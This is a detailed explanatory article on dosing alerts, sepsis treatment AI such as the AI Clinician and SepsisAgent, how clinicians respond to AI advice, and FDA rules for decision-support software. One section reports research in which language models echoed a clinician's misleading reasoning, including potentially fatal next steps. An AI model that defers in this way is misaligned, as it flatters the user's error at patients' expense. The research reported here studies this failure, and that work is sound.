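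The patient's history made the largest difference to how clinicians responded to the painkiller alerts, which concern CYP2C9, one of the genes that also affect the warfarin dose. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, clinicians overrode 60% of alerts for patients who had taken such a painkiller before. For other patients, the rate calculated from the published counts was only 4%. If a patient has already tolerated a drug, the doctor has some reason to continue it, but it could still cause harm at a higher dose or after the patient's kidneys get worse. Emergency staff overrode 4% of these alerts, while clinicians in family and internal medicine overrode 52%, perhaps because family doctors more often renew a drug that the patient already takes.

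Reviewers therefore need to assess both whether an alert's content is appropriate and whether it is relevant to the patient. Bauer, Busse and colleagues (2025) did this at Erlangen University Hospital in Germany, in *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*. For example, a warning that a drug can harm the kidneys may be correct but useless for a patient whose doctor checked their kidneys that morning.

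Wachter proposes reviewing alerts one by one and removing those that people always dismiss. This would reduce unnecessary alerts, but the dismissal rate alone is a risky guide, because both people who saw the San Francisco alert dismissed it even though it was correct. The size of the overdose is a better reason to keep an alert. PSNet recommends grouping alerts into tiers by severity and interrupting clinicians only for the most serious ones. It also suggests using kidney test results to limit warnings about kidney-damaging drugs to high-risk patients. Software makers have been reluctant to remove alerts because they fear liability if a patient comes to harm without one.

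### Reminders to order a blood test

Following a reminder to order a test takes more work than responding to a dose alert. The doctor has to order the test, the patient has to attend, the laboratory has to report the result, and someone then has to act on it. According to PSNet, a systematic review of computerised reminders found only minor improvements in the care processes they targeted. More tests are useful only if the results change treatment.

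A hypothetical example shows how hard it is to demonstrate that alerts benefit patients. Suppose 1,000 people start a drug that can raise potassium, and 20 of them develop a dangerous level without symptoms. A reminder increases testing from 60% to 70%, which finds two more of the 20. If one in four undetected cases would end in serious harm, and doctors act on every result, harm falls from 2 patients in 1,000 to 1.5. A trial would need about 110,000 patients in each group to detect that difference with 80% power. A trial of ordinary size can therefore show that a reminder increases testing, but could easily fail to show whether it reduces harm.

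The warfarin trials suggest that timing matters, since better-timed tests may explain part of the improvement with dosing software. A reminder also has to reach somebody who can order the test. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes alerts that interrupt the wrong people. One is meant for staff admitting a patient to hospital but also appears when an outpatient clinician opens the record. Another interrupts physicians who start checking a patient's home medicines before the pharmacist has finished. Clinicians override such alerts because they can't usefully act on them, so rewording the alerts would not help.

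### Blocking and advisory alerts

Blocking alerts are much harder to ignore. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* covers nearly 124,000 alerts at a specialty hospital that used three alert levels.

| Level | Alerts | Problem prescriptions intercepted |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 97% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 1% |

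The gap is very large, but the levels covered different problems. Most dose alerts were warnings, while the hospital had downgraded some other categories to reminders, so part of the gap may reflect how serious each problem looked to the prescriber. Intercepting an order also does not always prevent an injury. Still, the 1% figure means that more than 50,000 reminders changed almost nothing and took up attention needed for the warnings. Mandatory alerts made up only 3% of the total, which may have helped prescribers take them seriously.

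In *Computerized Dose Range Checking Using Hard and Soft Stop Alerts*, Balasuriya, Vyles and Bakerman (2017) compared prescribing in two children's intensive care units before and after an alert redesign. At first every alert was advisory, and doctors lowered the dose after one alert in ten. After the redesign, about a third of alerts were blocking, and doctors lowered the dose after 24.7% of the advisory ones, even though the alert rate had risen from 0.3% to 3.4%. If those rates are shares of all orders, the advisory alerts alone led to about six lower doses per 1,000 orders, compared with fewer than one before. More alerts therefore do not always mean less attention, at least when there are few alerts to begin with and the limits make sense. A before-and-after study cannot separate the effect of better limits from the effect of staff noticing a new system.

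Blocking a prescription can delay treatment the patient needs. A study of nearly 2,000 prescribers tested an alert that stopped them from combining warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the antibiotic the boy in San Francisco took, because the two drugs together can cause serious bleeding. Prescribers had to stop and speak to a pharmacist. The People's Pharmacy's *Safer Prescribing Still Elusive* reports that some patients went without important medicine for up to three days because the prescriber became distracted. The alert correctly flagged a dangerous combination, but these patients received neither that treatment nor a safer one. A blocking alert should therefore offer an alternative drug or a direct line to someone who can approve an exception.

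Blocking an order is easiest to justify when no plausible patient could need the dose. At DeKalb Medical in Georgia, a patient with dementia died after receiving ten times the maximum daily dose of a heart and blood pressure drug, according to PSQH's *Cutting Overridden Medication Safety Alerts at DeKalb Medical*. A block at five times the maximum would have stopped that dose and the one in San Francisco, but it would not stop a threefold overdose in a newborn. A much lower limit would block many doses that doctors intend.

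Preventing smaller errors requires a better ordering screen. Kirkendall, Kouril and colleagues searched two years of records at a children's hospital for large overdose orders and used a test version of the software to find out how they had happened. They note that some dosing errors result from flaws in system design. A screen that displayed "160 mg/kg = 6,160 mg = 38.5 tablets" before the doctor signed would have shown her the mistake when it was easiest to correct.

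### What to do when a flag appears

The following order is reasoned from the advice on alerts and lessons from individual cases. Hospitals would have to adapt it to each drug.

1. Decide whether the dose can wait. The boy's regular tablet could have waited for a phone call. A first antibiotic dose for a severe infection often can't, and an insulin drip keeps running whatever the screen shows. If waiting is dangerous, the prescriber should choose a dose that is safe even if the doubtful value turns out to be wrong.

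2. Confirm the measurement. Staff should repeat a result that does not fit the patient and find out when and how someone took the sample. If the result would be dangerous if true, they should treat it as true until the repeat comes back.

3. Check the inputs, above all the weight, the units and the age of the kidney test. PSNet's *Weighty Mistake* describes a girl who weighed 25 pounds, or 11.3 kg, but whose record gave 25 kg. She received four doses that were too large before her mother, a medical student, noticed the weight on the discharge papers. The correct dose was 113 mg, so the wrong weight would have raised it to about 250 mg. That is a normal amount for a larger child, and a check that used the weight in the record would have accepted it.

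4. Recalculate, or dose by hand if the software's answer still looks wrong. The calculation should end in something a person can picture, such as the number of tablets or vials. PSNet also describes a nurse who misread an order for 800 mg of phenytoin as 8,000 mg. She took 32 vials from three dispensing machines, where four would have been enough, and the patient died within minutes. The electronic order was correct, so no check at the ordering stage could have caught the error.

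5. Escalate if the answer is still unclear. Kaushal (2003), in *Medication Overdose*, describes a resident who wrote a phenytoin order per kilogram per "d" without making clear whether this meant day or dose. The patient received about three times the right amount. A pharmacist called the resident later that day, and a blood test showed a level of 98, far above the therapeutic range of 10 to 20. Staff then stopped the drug and waited for the level to fall. The call came after the overdose, but it prevented further doses.

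6. Record the reason. At Phoenix Children's Hospital, a doctor who wants to proceed against a dose alert has to give one, and the system passes it to the pharmacist who checks the order. Healthcare Innovation's *EHR Solution for Pediatric Dose Range Checking* reports that doctors cancelled or corrected the order in more than half of cases. A reason such as "dose agreed with the kidney specialist" gives the pharmacist something to verify, which a click on "OK" does not.

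7. Set the next check, with a date and the name of the person who will read the result. Otherwise a test can come back abnormal after the doctor who ordered it has gone home.

Each step needs an owner and a fallback.

| Step | Owner | If nobody answers | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to wait | Prescriber, while the nurse holds the dose | On-call doctor decides before the delay becomes harmful | Delays in the warfarin alert study; otherwise expert opinion |
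| Confirm the measurement | Nurse or laboratory | Prescriber acts on the more dangerous possibility | Expert opinion |
| Check the inputs | Pharmacist | Nurse checks weight and units with a colleague | Case reports |
| Recalculate | Pharmacist | On-call pharmacist, or a written protocol | Case reports |
| Escalate | Whoever still has a doubt | Next senior person on a published list | Case reports and expert opinion |
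| Record the reason | Prescriber | Pharmacist does not release a non-urgent dose | Uncontrolled results from one hospital |
| Set the next check | Prescriber | Pharmacist or clinic contacts the patient | Reviews showing small gains in care processes |

The choice of owners and fallbacks is a matter of judgement, and a small hospital without a pharmacist at night will need different ones. Every hospital needs a time limit for answering flags, because an unanswered advisory flag lets a wrong dose through and an unanswered blocking flag can keep a sick patient waiting for days. The limit might be 15 minutes for an insulin drip and several hours for a tablet that prevents infection.

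The people who carry out these steps also need permission to stop. Wachter says that the nurse in San Francisco did not feel she had the authority to stop and check. She was the last professional to see the tablets and the only one who had to count them out, but asking about the dose meant interrupting a busy senior colleague, while scanning the barcode took a second. A hospital can make asking easier by giving nurses a pharmacist's direct number and by treating a call as worthwhile even when the dose turns out to be correct.

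## Sepsis: an AI that recommends fluids and vasopressors

A dose alert works only if somebody knows roughly what the right dose is, and in sepsis often nobody does. Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Blood pressure can fall too low to supply the organs, so doctors give fluids into a vein to fill the blood vessels and vasopressors, such as noradrenaline, to tighten them. Too little treatment leaves the organs short of blood, but excess fluid collects in the lungs and other tissues, and too much vasopressor raises the risk of bleeding and stroke.

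In the traditional approach described in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, doctors aim for a mean arterial pressure (the average over a heartbeat) above 65 mmHg, give at least 30 mL of fluid per kilogram, and add vasopressors if that is not enough. But one target does not suit every patient, and specialists still disagree about how to balance fluids and vasopressors. Nor does a good blood pressure show that the treatment was right, because some treatments that improved blood pressure have worsened survival. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) calls the effect of treatment on an individual's outcome largely unknowable, so a doctor who approves a dose may never find out whether it was right.

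### How the AI Clinician learned its doses

In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) tried to learn the balance between fluids and vasopressors from past patients. Their system, the AI Clinician, is a learned policy built in six steps.

1. The developers took the records of 17,083 intensive care admissions in Boston, with 48 variables such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. They divided up to 72 hours around the start of sepsis into four-hour blocks.
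2. An algorithm sorted these blocks into 750 groups with similar values. Each group is a patient state.
3. The developers split the doses of fluid and of vasopressor into five levels each, starting at none, which gives 25 possible combinations.
4. For each state and combination, they counted which states patients moved to next. They left out moves that occurred fewer than five times, so that the software would not recommend something doctors had hardly tried.
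5. A patient who survived for 90 days earned 100 points, and one who died lost 100.
6. The algorithm revised the choice for each state until no change would raise the expected score.

The developers then tested the policy on the records of 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive care units. They estimated a score of 84.5 for the policy and 56.9 for the doctors. On average, the policy recommended less fluid than the doctors gave. It would have kept patients on vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with 17% under the doctors.

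If survival is worth 100 points and death −100, a score of 84.5 means that about 8% of patients die. The developers applied a small discount to later outcomes, which would make the implied death rate even lower. In the test hospitals, 16.4% of patients died. Halving deaths from sepsis would be extraordinary in a field where, as Komorowski and colleagues note, new treatments had failed for more than a decade.

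### Why critics doubted the score

No patient had been treated on the policy's advice. The score came from off-policy evaluation, which uses the records of patients whom doctors treated without the policy to estimate how it would perform. The usual method, importance sampling, gives most weight to patients whose treatment happened to match what the policy would have recommended. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) compares this to picking out the matching records and ignoring the rest.

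Very few records match the policy for long. If doctors agreed with it in 60% of four-hour blocks, independently each time, only 0.6^18 of patients would match for all 18 blocks of a 72-hour period. That is about one in 10,000, or eight of the 79,073 admissions. The developers relaxed the rule by assuming that the policy would choose some other dose 1% of the time, so a patient with one mismatch still counts. But each mismatch cuts the patient's weight by a factor of roughly 2,400, other things being equal, so a small minority of patients can still determine the result.

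The patients who match may also be healthier in ways that the records do not show. In an invented example, 1,000 patients are in the same recorded state and the dose does not affect anyone's survival, but a doctor at the bedside can see that 200 of them are sicker.

| | Received the recommended dose | Received another dose |
|---|---|---|
| Less ill | 720 patients, 72 deaths | 80 patients, 8 deaths |
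| More ill | 40 patients, 16 deaths | 160 patients, 64 deaths |
| Mortality | 11.6% | 30.0% |

Overall, 16% of these patients die. Off-policy evaluation would predict that following the policy reduces mortality to 11.6%, although the true effect is zero. In the test data for the AI Clinician, mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched its recommendations. Either a good policy or this bias would produce that pattern.

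In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter and colleagues built a similar model and found that a policy of giving no drugs at all usually scored higher than the doctors. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that the method evaluates a no-drug policy using only patients who needed no drugs, who are the healthiest. They argued that the AI Clinician could not have gained its score this way because it recommends more vasopressor than doctors give. They also pointed out that Jeter's group had used a different model and only 5,366 patients.

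The reply explains the strange result and rules out the crudest form of the bias, but it concedes that the method can favour a dangerous policy because of which patients match it. A milder bias would be hard to tell from a real benefit. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes a direct test by Oberst and Sontag, who simulated sepsis patients and hid their glucose and diabetes status from the learning algorithm. The simulator showed how patients would actually have fared under the learned policy, and off-policy evaluation had overestimated how well they would do.

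Intensive care records often lack relevant information. For example, no device records the fluid that patients lose through their skin and breath. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* warns that software may therefore recommend more fluid when the doctor can see that the patient is already swollen with it.

Other objections concern the design. The system works in four-hour blocks, but blood pressure can collapse within minutes, and Komorowski and colleagues agree that the blocks are coarse. In about a third of the 750 states, 5% or fewer of patients had received the dose the policy recommends, so there is little evidence about that dose's effects. The records also date laboratory results to when staff took the sample, so the policy sometimes used results that doctors did not yet have. The developers describe the system as a proof of concept and "nowhere near ready"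 to be a medical device.

### Doses that clinicians defined as unsafe

Researchers can check a policy for obvious dangers even when nobody knows the best dose. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) is a study by the same research group with safety engineers. They asked expert clinicians to define four dosing hazards, then counted how often doctors in the Boston records had given doses that met those definitions. Central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart, is a rough guide to how full the circulation is.

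| Patient | Unsafe dose | How often doctors gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pressure below 55 mmHg | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 53.7% |
| Mean pressure above 95 mmHg | Vasopressor at the top level, above 0.65 µg/kg/min | 2.5% |
| Mean pressure of 55 or less and central venous pressure of 5 or less | No fluid | 54% |
| Mean pressure of 75 or more, over 10 litres of fluid retained and central venous pressure of 15 or more | Over 240 mL of fluid an hour | 37.4% |

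The AI Clinician chose the unsafe dose less often than doctors in three situations, and the difference was not significant for patients whose pressures were both low. Festor and colleagues then retrained it with a penalty of 30 points for every unsafe choice. Across 984,269 decision points, doctors made 21,489 unsafe choices, the original AI Clinician made 20,079 and the retrained version made 18,929.

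The retrained policy made 12% fewer unsafe choices than doctors, but it still made an unsafe choice in about one of every 52 decisions, because a penalty discourages a choice without ruling it out. A blocking flag could stop these doses at the bedside using a few numbers from the monitor and the fluid chart. It would need an override because some patients with bleeding around the brain need high blood pressure.

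The study does not show that the software is safer than doctors. Doctors more often left low blood pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise less ill, and may have done so deliberately. Festor and colleagues also acknowledge that the data include some people at the end of life. The study did not measure whether the unsafe doses led to worse outcomes.

The scores from off-policy evaluation are also hard to believe. The original policy scored 99.5, the retrained one 90 and the doctors 0. If the scale is the same as in 2018, a score of 0 means half of the doctors' patients died, but 90-day mortality in the original Boston data was 18.9%.

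### SepsisAgent and other tests on records

*Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes SepsisAgent, in which a language model proposes several combinations of fluid and vasopressor. A second model, trained on about 14,000 intensive care stays, predicts how the patient would respond to each, and the language model then chooses a dose. In tests on held-out records, SepsisAgent had a higher estimated value than the other systems, followed guidelines more closely and chose fewer unsafe doses.

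The same paper gives good reason to distrust the estimated values. GPT-4.1-mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model with no special training, scored 6.13 on one measure, compared with 5.06 for the doctors. Yet it followed sepsis guidelines less often (81% against 95%) and overdosed patients in 2.18% of decisions, more than ten times the doctors' rate of 0.19%. The measures are also inconsistent with each other. When Wu and colleagues gave Gemini-3-Flash access to the patient simulator, its score fell from 8.17 to 4.05 on one measure and rose from 9.09 to 10.01 on another.

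SepsisAgent has been tested only on the records of past patients. Research published in 2025 on when to add vasopressin, a second vasopressor, also used such records, so it can show that some timings are associated with better survival but not that they cause it. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, finds that most evidence on AI-guided fluids also comes from such records. According to the review, decision support is appropriate at this stage, but unsupervised use needs stronger evidence.

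### What doctors do with the advice

If the policy can be wrong, safety depends on the doctor who approves the dose. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, tested this with 86 intensive care doctors. They belong to the group that developed the AI Clinician and report that a prospective evaluation of it was under way. Each doctor prescribed fluid and vasopressor for 16 patients on a computer, the first four for practice. Depending on the case, the doctor saw the patient's data either alone or with one of three kinds of extra information. The table gives the average shift in dose, in either direction, compared with doctors who saw only the data.

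| Extra information | Fluid | Vasopressor |
|---|---|---|
| Doses that other doctors had given similar patients | 70 mL/h | 0.04 µg/kg/min |
| The AI Clinician's dose | 90 mL/h | 0.05 µg/kg/min |
| The AI Clinician's dose with an explanation | 85 mL/h | 0.05 µg/kg/min |

A shift of 90 mL an hour adds up to more than two litres over a day. Only the shifts with the AI Clinician's advice were statistically significant. But this is weak evidence that software persuades doctors more than colleagues do, because the gap between 70 and 90 mL an hour is small and two groups of doctors would differ somewhat even without advice. The experiment also cannot show whether the new doses were better, because the cases had no agreed answer.

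The explanation, which listed the five patient features that contributed most to the choice of state, made no clear difference. Neither doctors' ratings of its usefulness, nor their experience, nor their attitude to AI predicted how closely they followed the advice. *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* tested deliberately wrong advice on antidepressants, and Nagendran and colleagues report that explanations did not protect clinicians from it either.

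#### Catching unsafe advice

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) ran the test in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor and a researcher playing the nurse, in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*. Each of 38 doctors saw six patients and chose doses for each one before and after seeing a recommendation. The researchers had invented all the recommendations, including two for each doctor that were deliberately unsafe, with extreme doses.

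Doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations if the system were about to carry them out automatically. The figure rises to 92% if it includes doctors who asked for a senior opinion, which would probably also have led to the recommendation being stopped. Doctors said they would also stop 29% of the safe recommendations.

A third of the advice in the simulation was unsafe, but the share would be much smaller in practice. If 20 in 1,000 recommendations were unsafe, close to the rate for the retrained AI Clinician, doctors stopping advice at the rates seen in the simulation would stop about 17 of them and miss three. They would also stop about 284 safe recommendations, which would make up roughly 94% of all stops. Some of those would be reasonable disagreements, but doctors might also learn that stopping is usually unnecessary, as they do with the alerts they override.

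Doctors would probably catch fewer than 83% of everyday errors. The unsafe doses in the study were extreme, nobody hurried the doctors, and the researchers had told them that the tool had never been tested prospectively. People catch far fewer errors when the errors are harder to recognise. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study of 50 general practitioners in which only 10% disagreed with wrong advice about a skin problem.

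Doctors can also be influenced by advice they reject. After seeing an unsafe recommendation, they changed their vasopressor dose by an average of 0.08 µg/kg/min, compared with 0.01 after a safe one. The unsafe doses were further from what doctors would normally give, so moving even a small part of the way towards them changed the prescription more. A record that contained only "stopped" would not show this change in dose.

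The nurse tried to change each doctor's mind about one piece of unsafe advice. Two junior doctors gave in and allowed the unsafe dose. Junior doctors also asked for a second opinion more often than senior ones (70% compared with 28%), so they need someone senior available when they use such a tool.

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, analysed where 19 of these doctors looked. Their eyes rested on the AI screen an average of 962 times in unsafe cases and 704 times in safe ones. The extra attention went almost entirely to the recommended dose. Doctors did not look noticeably more at the explanations, though the sample was too small to rule out a difference. They also did not check the chart or monitor more often. They seem to have recognised a strange dose without investigating why it was recommended. That catches extreme doses but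 would not catch a plausible dose calculated from a wrong blood pressure.

### Changing the advice instead of accepting it

The advice may be worst for complex patients, the ones doctors most want help with. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) evaluated another sepsis system on the records of 6,928 patients. Overall, the system's recommendations scored higher than the doctors' decisions. They scored lower for patients with abnormal results in several organ systems, although that difference could be due to chance. These scores, too, come from off-policy evaluation.

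The researchers then randomly assigned 228 US critical care physicians to three kinds of advice on complex cases. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand, so this experiment could measure how good the physicians' decisions were.

| Advice shown | Doctors who chose an optimal treatment | Expected result if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | Not applicable |
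| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Doctors who saw one recommended treatment made far better choices than the recommendation. They often chose a treatment one step away from it, such as the same fluid with slightly more vasopressor, and did so more often when the advice was poor. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that seeing a single recommendation made doctors reconsider the case, and a few participants said it had.

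However, none of the three groups differed significantly from doctors without advice. Doctors given one recommendation chose exactly that treatment 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% for unaided doctors, and the increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor. These doctors therefore improved some of the bad advice and followed some of it.

A clinician's approval is therefore a useful check but not an independent one. The doctor usually sees the software's dose before choosing one and may have little time to reconsider. (The FDA also considers urgency when deciding whether such software is a medical device.) Hospitals cannot judge the check by acceptance rates alone, because a dose one step away from the recommendation would count as a rejection even though the recommendation shaped it.

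### When the clinician influences the model

Clinicians can also influence a language model by telling it what they think before asking for advice. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested this in March 2026 with 61 published diagnostic cases and 21 configurations of eight models, all of which now have successors. Each model first worked on a case alone, then received it again with a clinician's reasoning and an instruction to do its own analysis.

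When expert reasoning included the correct diagnosis, the models listed that diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often. Some of this gain came from the models repeating the diagnosis they were given. When the reasoning left out the correct diagnosis, accuracy fell by 5.4 points on average and by 29.8 points for GPT-4o, the worst affected model.

The misleading reasoning also included harmful next steps, some of which clinicians had rated as potentially fatal. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the potentially fatal steps, while one version of Gemini 3 Pro, among the most resistant models, repeated 11.1%. Running each case 20 times and keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of the answers reduced the average repetition rate for potentially fatal steps from 32.1% to 5.3%. Telling the model that the clinician was unsure also helped it recover lost accuracy.

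These were simulated conversations about diagnosis, so the percentages do not apply to dosing, but the same problem could easily arise there. Suppose a doctor writes that a patient with sepsis looks dehydrated and asks how much fluid to give. If the model recommends a litre, the doctor may take this as a second opinion, even though the model has partly repeated the doctor's assumption. The software could instead base its dose on the patient's data alone, and the doctor could enter a dose before seeing the software's, as in the simulated ward. A large difference between the two would be a reason to examine the patient again.

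## United States: when dosing software counts as a medical device

US law exempts some clinical software from medical device regulation if a clinician can review its advice independently. The exemption comes from the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, which removed five kinds of software from the definition of a device. One of them is clinical decision support, a broad term for software that helps clinicians make decisions about patients.

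Congress set four criteria for this exemption in law, and *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a nonbinding FDA guidance, explains how the agency interprets them. FDA issued the guidance on 6 January 2026 to replace the 2022 version, then reissued it on 29 January with a small correction.

Several safeguards in device law do not apply to exempt software. According to FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022), a device manufacturer must follow quality rules, report deaths and serious injuries that its product may have caused, and tell FDA within 10 working days of starting a correction to reduce a health risk. Most Class II devices also need 510(k) clearance. Because the maker of exempt software has none of these duties, a hospital may have to discover for itself that an update has made the doses worse.

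FDA applies the criteria to each function of a product separately. A program that displays a patient's drug levels and also calculates the next dose can therefore be partly exempt and partly a device.

### The four criteria

Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a set of FDA slides, give the wording of the law. In simpler terms, exempt software must meet all of these criteria:

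1. **Data source.** It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a signal or pattern from a system that measures the body.
2. **Medical information.** It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. **Recommendation.** It supports health professionals or gives them recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
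4. **Independent review.** It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The data source criterion depends partly on measurement frequency. A single laboratory glucose result in the patient's record is medical information, but repeated readings from a continuous glucose sensor form a pattern. FDA acknowledges a continuum between the two. It exempts software that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and suggests several intravenous fluids. But it treats hourly oxygen readings as a pattern, and does the same for repeated tests over 24 hours for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases.

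By analogy, INR tests taken weeks apart probably count as separate results, while hourly glucose checks during an insulin drip look like a pattern. Two vancomycin levels from the same dosing interval are harder to classify.

A learned policy could have difficulty meeting the medical information criterion. FDA expects well-understood and accepted sources, such as guidelines or peer-reviewed studies, to support the relevance of each input. Software does not meet the criterion if it uses genetic variants with no established relevance to its advice. A warfarin formula that uses a reported CYP2C9 result is more likely to meet it, because the formula resembles an example of exempt software in which a clinician enters the result of an authorised cancer gene test.

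Software can meet the recommendation criterion only if it advises professionals. Software that advises patients or caregivers is a device, although FDA chooses not to regulate some low-risk products, such as reminders to take medicine on a schedule a clinician has set. UpDoc, which adjusts insulin for people at home, therefore went through 510(k) clearance.

The US health secretary can remove the exemption from a particular software function that is reasonably likely to have serious health consequences, but must first give notice and invite comments.

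### FDA's own examples

Several examples in the guidance concern drugs or measurements that dosing software uses.

| Software | FDA's position | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flags low potassium or magnesium when a clinician prescribes digoxin | Not a device | Compares results with limits that the laboratory or clinician has set |
| Assesses the likelihood of digoxin toxicity and advises an antidote for patients at high risk | Device | Gives a specific answer for an urgent decision |
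| Calculates a patient's mealtime insulin dose | Device | Advises a patient on an urgent decision |
| Uses laboratory glucose results and a diagnosis of prediabetes to list next steps | Not a device | Gives a clinician options based on separate results |
| Checks a continuous glucose sensor every 30 minutes and warns the clinician of possible hypoglycaemia | Device | Analyses a pattern and supports an urgent decision |
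| Detects possible sepsis and raises an alarm | Device | Gives a specific answer for an urgent decision |

The exempt examples assume that the clinician can also review the basis for the advice.

The two digoxin examples show where FDA draws the line. Low potassium makes this heart drug's toxic effects more likely. After seeing the potassium flag, the clinician still has to decide whether to correct the potassium, lower the dose or choose another drug. The toxicity software itself picks a treatment, antibody fragments that bind digoxin, for a patient who may be in immediate danger. Both programs use ordinary laboratory results, so the difference comes from their output and how quickly the clinician must act.

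Many monitoring flags resemble the potassium example. FDA also exempts reminders to order a routine diabetes test, which flag that a measurement is due. A flag can therefore be exempt even when the dose recommendation it accompanies is not. Deoras said at a town hall in March that alerts have no automatic exemption (FDA, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, town hall transcript, 2026). An alert can qualify if it meets all the criteria and leaves the clinician enough time to consider its basis.

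### What changed from 2022

Industry and a senior senator criticized the 2022 guidance. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics argued that it imposed limits without a clear legal basis and held back new products.

In its 2022 guidance, FDA said that software offering one specific answer instead of a list of options was a device. FDA dropped that statement from the 2026 version but still says that a "specific preventive, diagnostic or treatment output or directive" fails the recommendation criterion (Gonzalez and Newberger, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, 2026).

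FDA has added an exception for cases where only one option is clinically appropriate. If the software meets the other criteria, the agency will use enforcement discretion, meaning it does not intend to enforce device requirements. One example is software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

The software in this exception is still legally a device. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that FDA can therefore withdraw the exception, and they find it unclear why the agency did not reinterpret the criterion instead. They also note that FDA made the changes without asking for public comment, and they question whether it has put innovation ahead of patient safety. They worry most about software that gives risk scores or likely diagnoses without proper validation.

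The other change is that FDA now considers the urgency of a decision under the independent review criterion, rather than under the recommendation criterion as it did in 2022. Gonzalez and Newberger see little practical effect, because failing either criterion already makes software a device. But the change limits the new exception, which covers software that fails only the recommendation criterion. Software that gives a single recommendation for an urgent decision also fails independent review, so it stays regulated.

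FDA does not set a number of minutes or hours that makes a decision urgent. Its guidance allows a general prediction of heart problems under the exception, but not a prediction for the next 24 hours. At the town hall, FDA added that some software predicting harm within 24 hours could still qualify, and that use in acute care does not by itself decide whether software qualifies. The test is whether the clinician has time to consider the basis for the advice. A pharmacist may have hours before the next vancomycin dose, while a doctor whose patient's blood pressure is collapsing has almost no time.

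### Is one calculated dose a recommendation?

The criteria are hardest to apply to a common kind of dosing agent, one that gives a clinician a single number. In the earlier example of the invented drug, the software estimated a clearance of 3.06 L/h after a blood test and recommended 1,530 mg a day. Suppose a hospital pharmacist sees this recommendation several hours before the next dose is due.

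There is a reasonable case for calling a single calculated dose a recommendation. The pharmacist can reject or change the dose and has time to check the calculation. The law refers to recommendations about treatment, and its wording neither excludes numbers nor requires more than one option. FDA already declines to enforce its rules against some software that names a single antibiotic or gives a single risk score.

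There is also a strong case for calling a recommended dose a specific treatment output, because a dose in milligrams is more specific than a drug name, and none of the examples of acceptable single recommendations contains a dose. FDA's *Product Classification* also lists "calculator, drug dose" as a Class II device that needs a 510(k).

That listing does not establish that every dose calculator is a device. RegDataLab's *NDC — Calculator, Drug Dose Class II* shows seven recent clearances of this type, all for insulin products. Insulin software often advises patients or supports urgent decisions, which can be enough to make it a device. Innolitics' *21 CFR 868.1890* shows a separate type called "Sparse Sample PK Profile and Dosing Software", which fairly describes a program that works from one or two drug levels, but it lists no devices of that type. Makers may regard such programs as exempt,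 or they may have brought them to market by another route.

The exception for single recommendations does not fit this case well. It applies when only one option is clinically appropriate, but with a clearance of 3.06 L/h, any dose from about 1,220 to 1,840 mg a day gives a predicted AUC between 400 and 600. The developer could avoid the problem by showing several doses:

| Daily dose | Predicted AUC |
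|---|---|
| 1,250 mg | 408 |
| 1,500 mg | 490 |
| 1,750 mg | 572 |

FDA accepts a list of treatment options, even a ranked one, as long as the software is not meant to replace or direct the clinician's judgement. Given a list of doses, most pharmacists would probably choose the middle one, which is almost the same as the single recommendation. The software's legal status could then depend on how the screen presents a calculation, although the risk to the patient has barely changed. There is also little reason to think a list improves decisions. In the sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, doctors who saw two or three options chose about as well as doctors who saw no advice.

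It is safer for developers to assume that a single calculated dose counts as a specific treatment output. FDA invites unsure developers to request a formal answer about their product before they sell it.

### Simple dose calculators

Under a separate 2022 policy, FDA does not intend to regulate software that automates simple calculations taught in medical school and routinely used in practice, such as body mass index or a baby's expected delivery date. FDA compares these tools to paper charts and spreadsheets.

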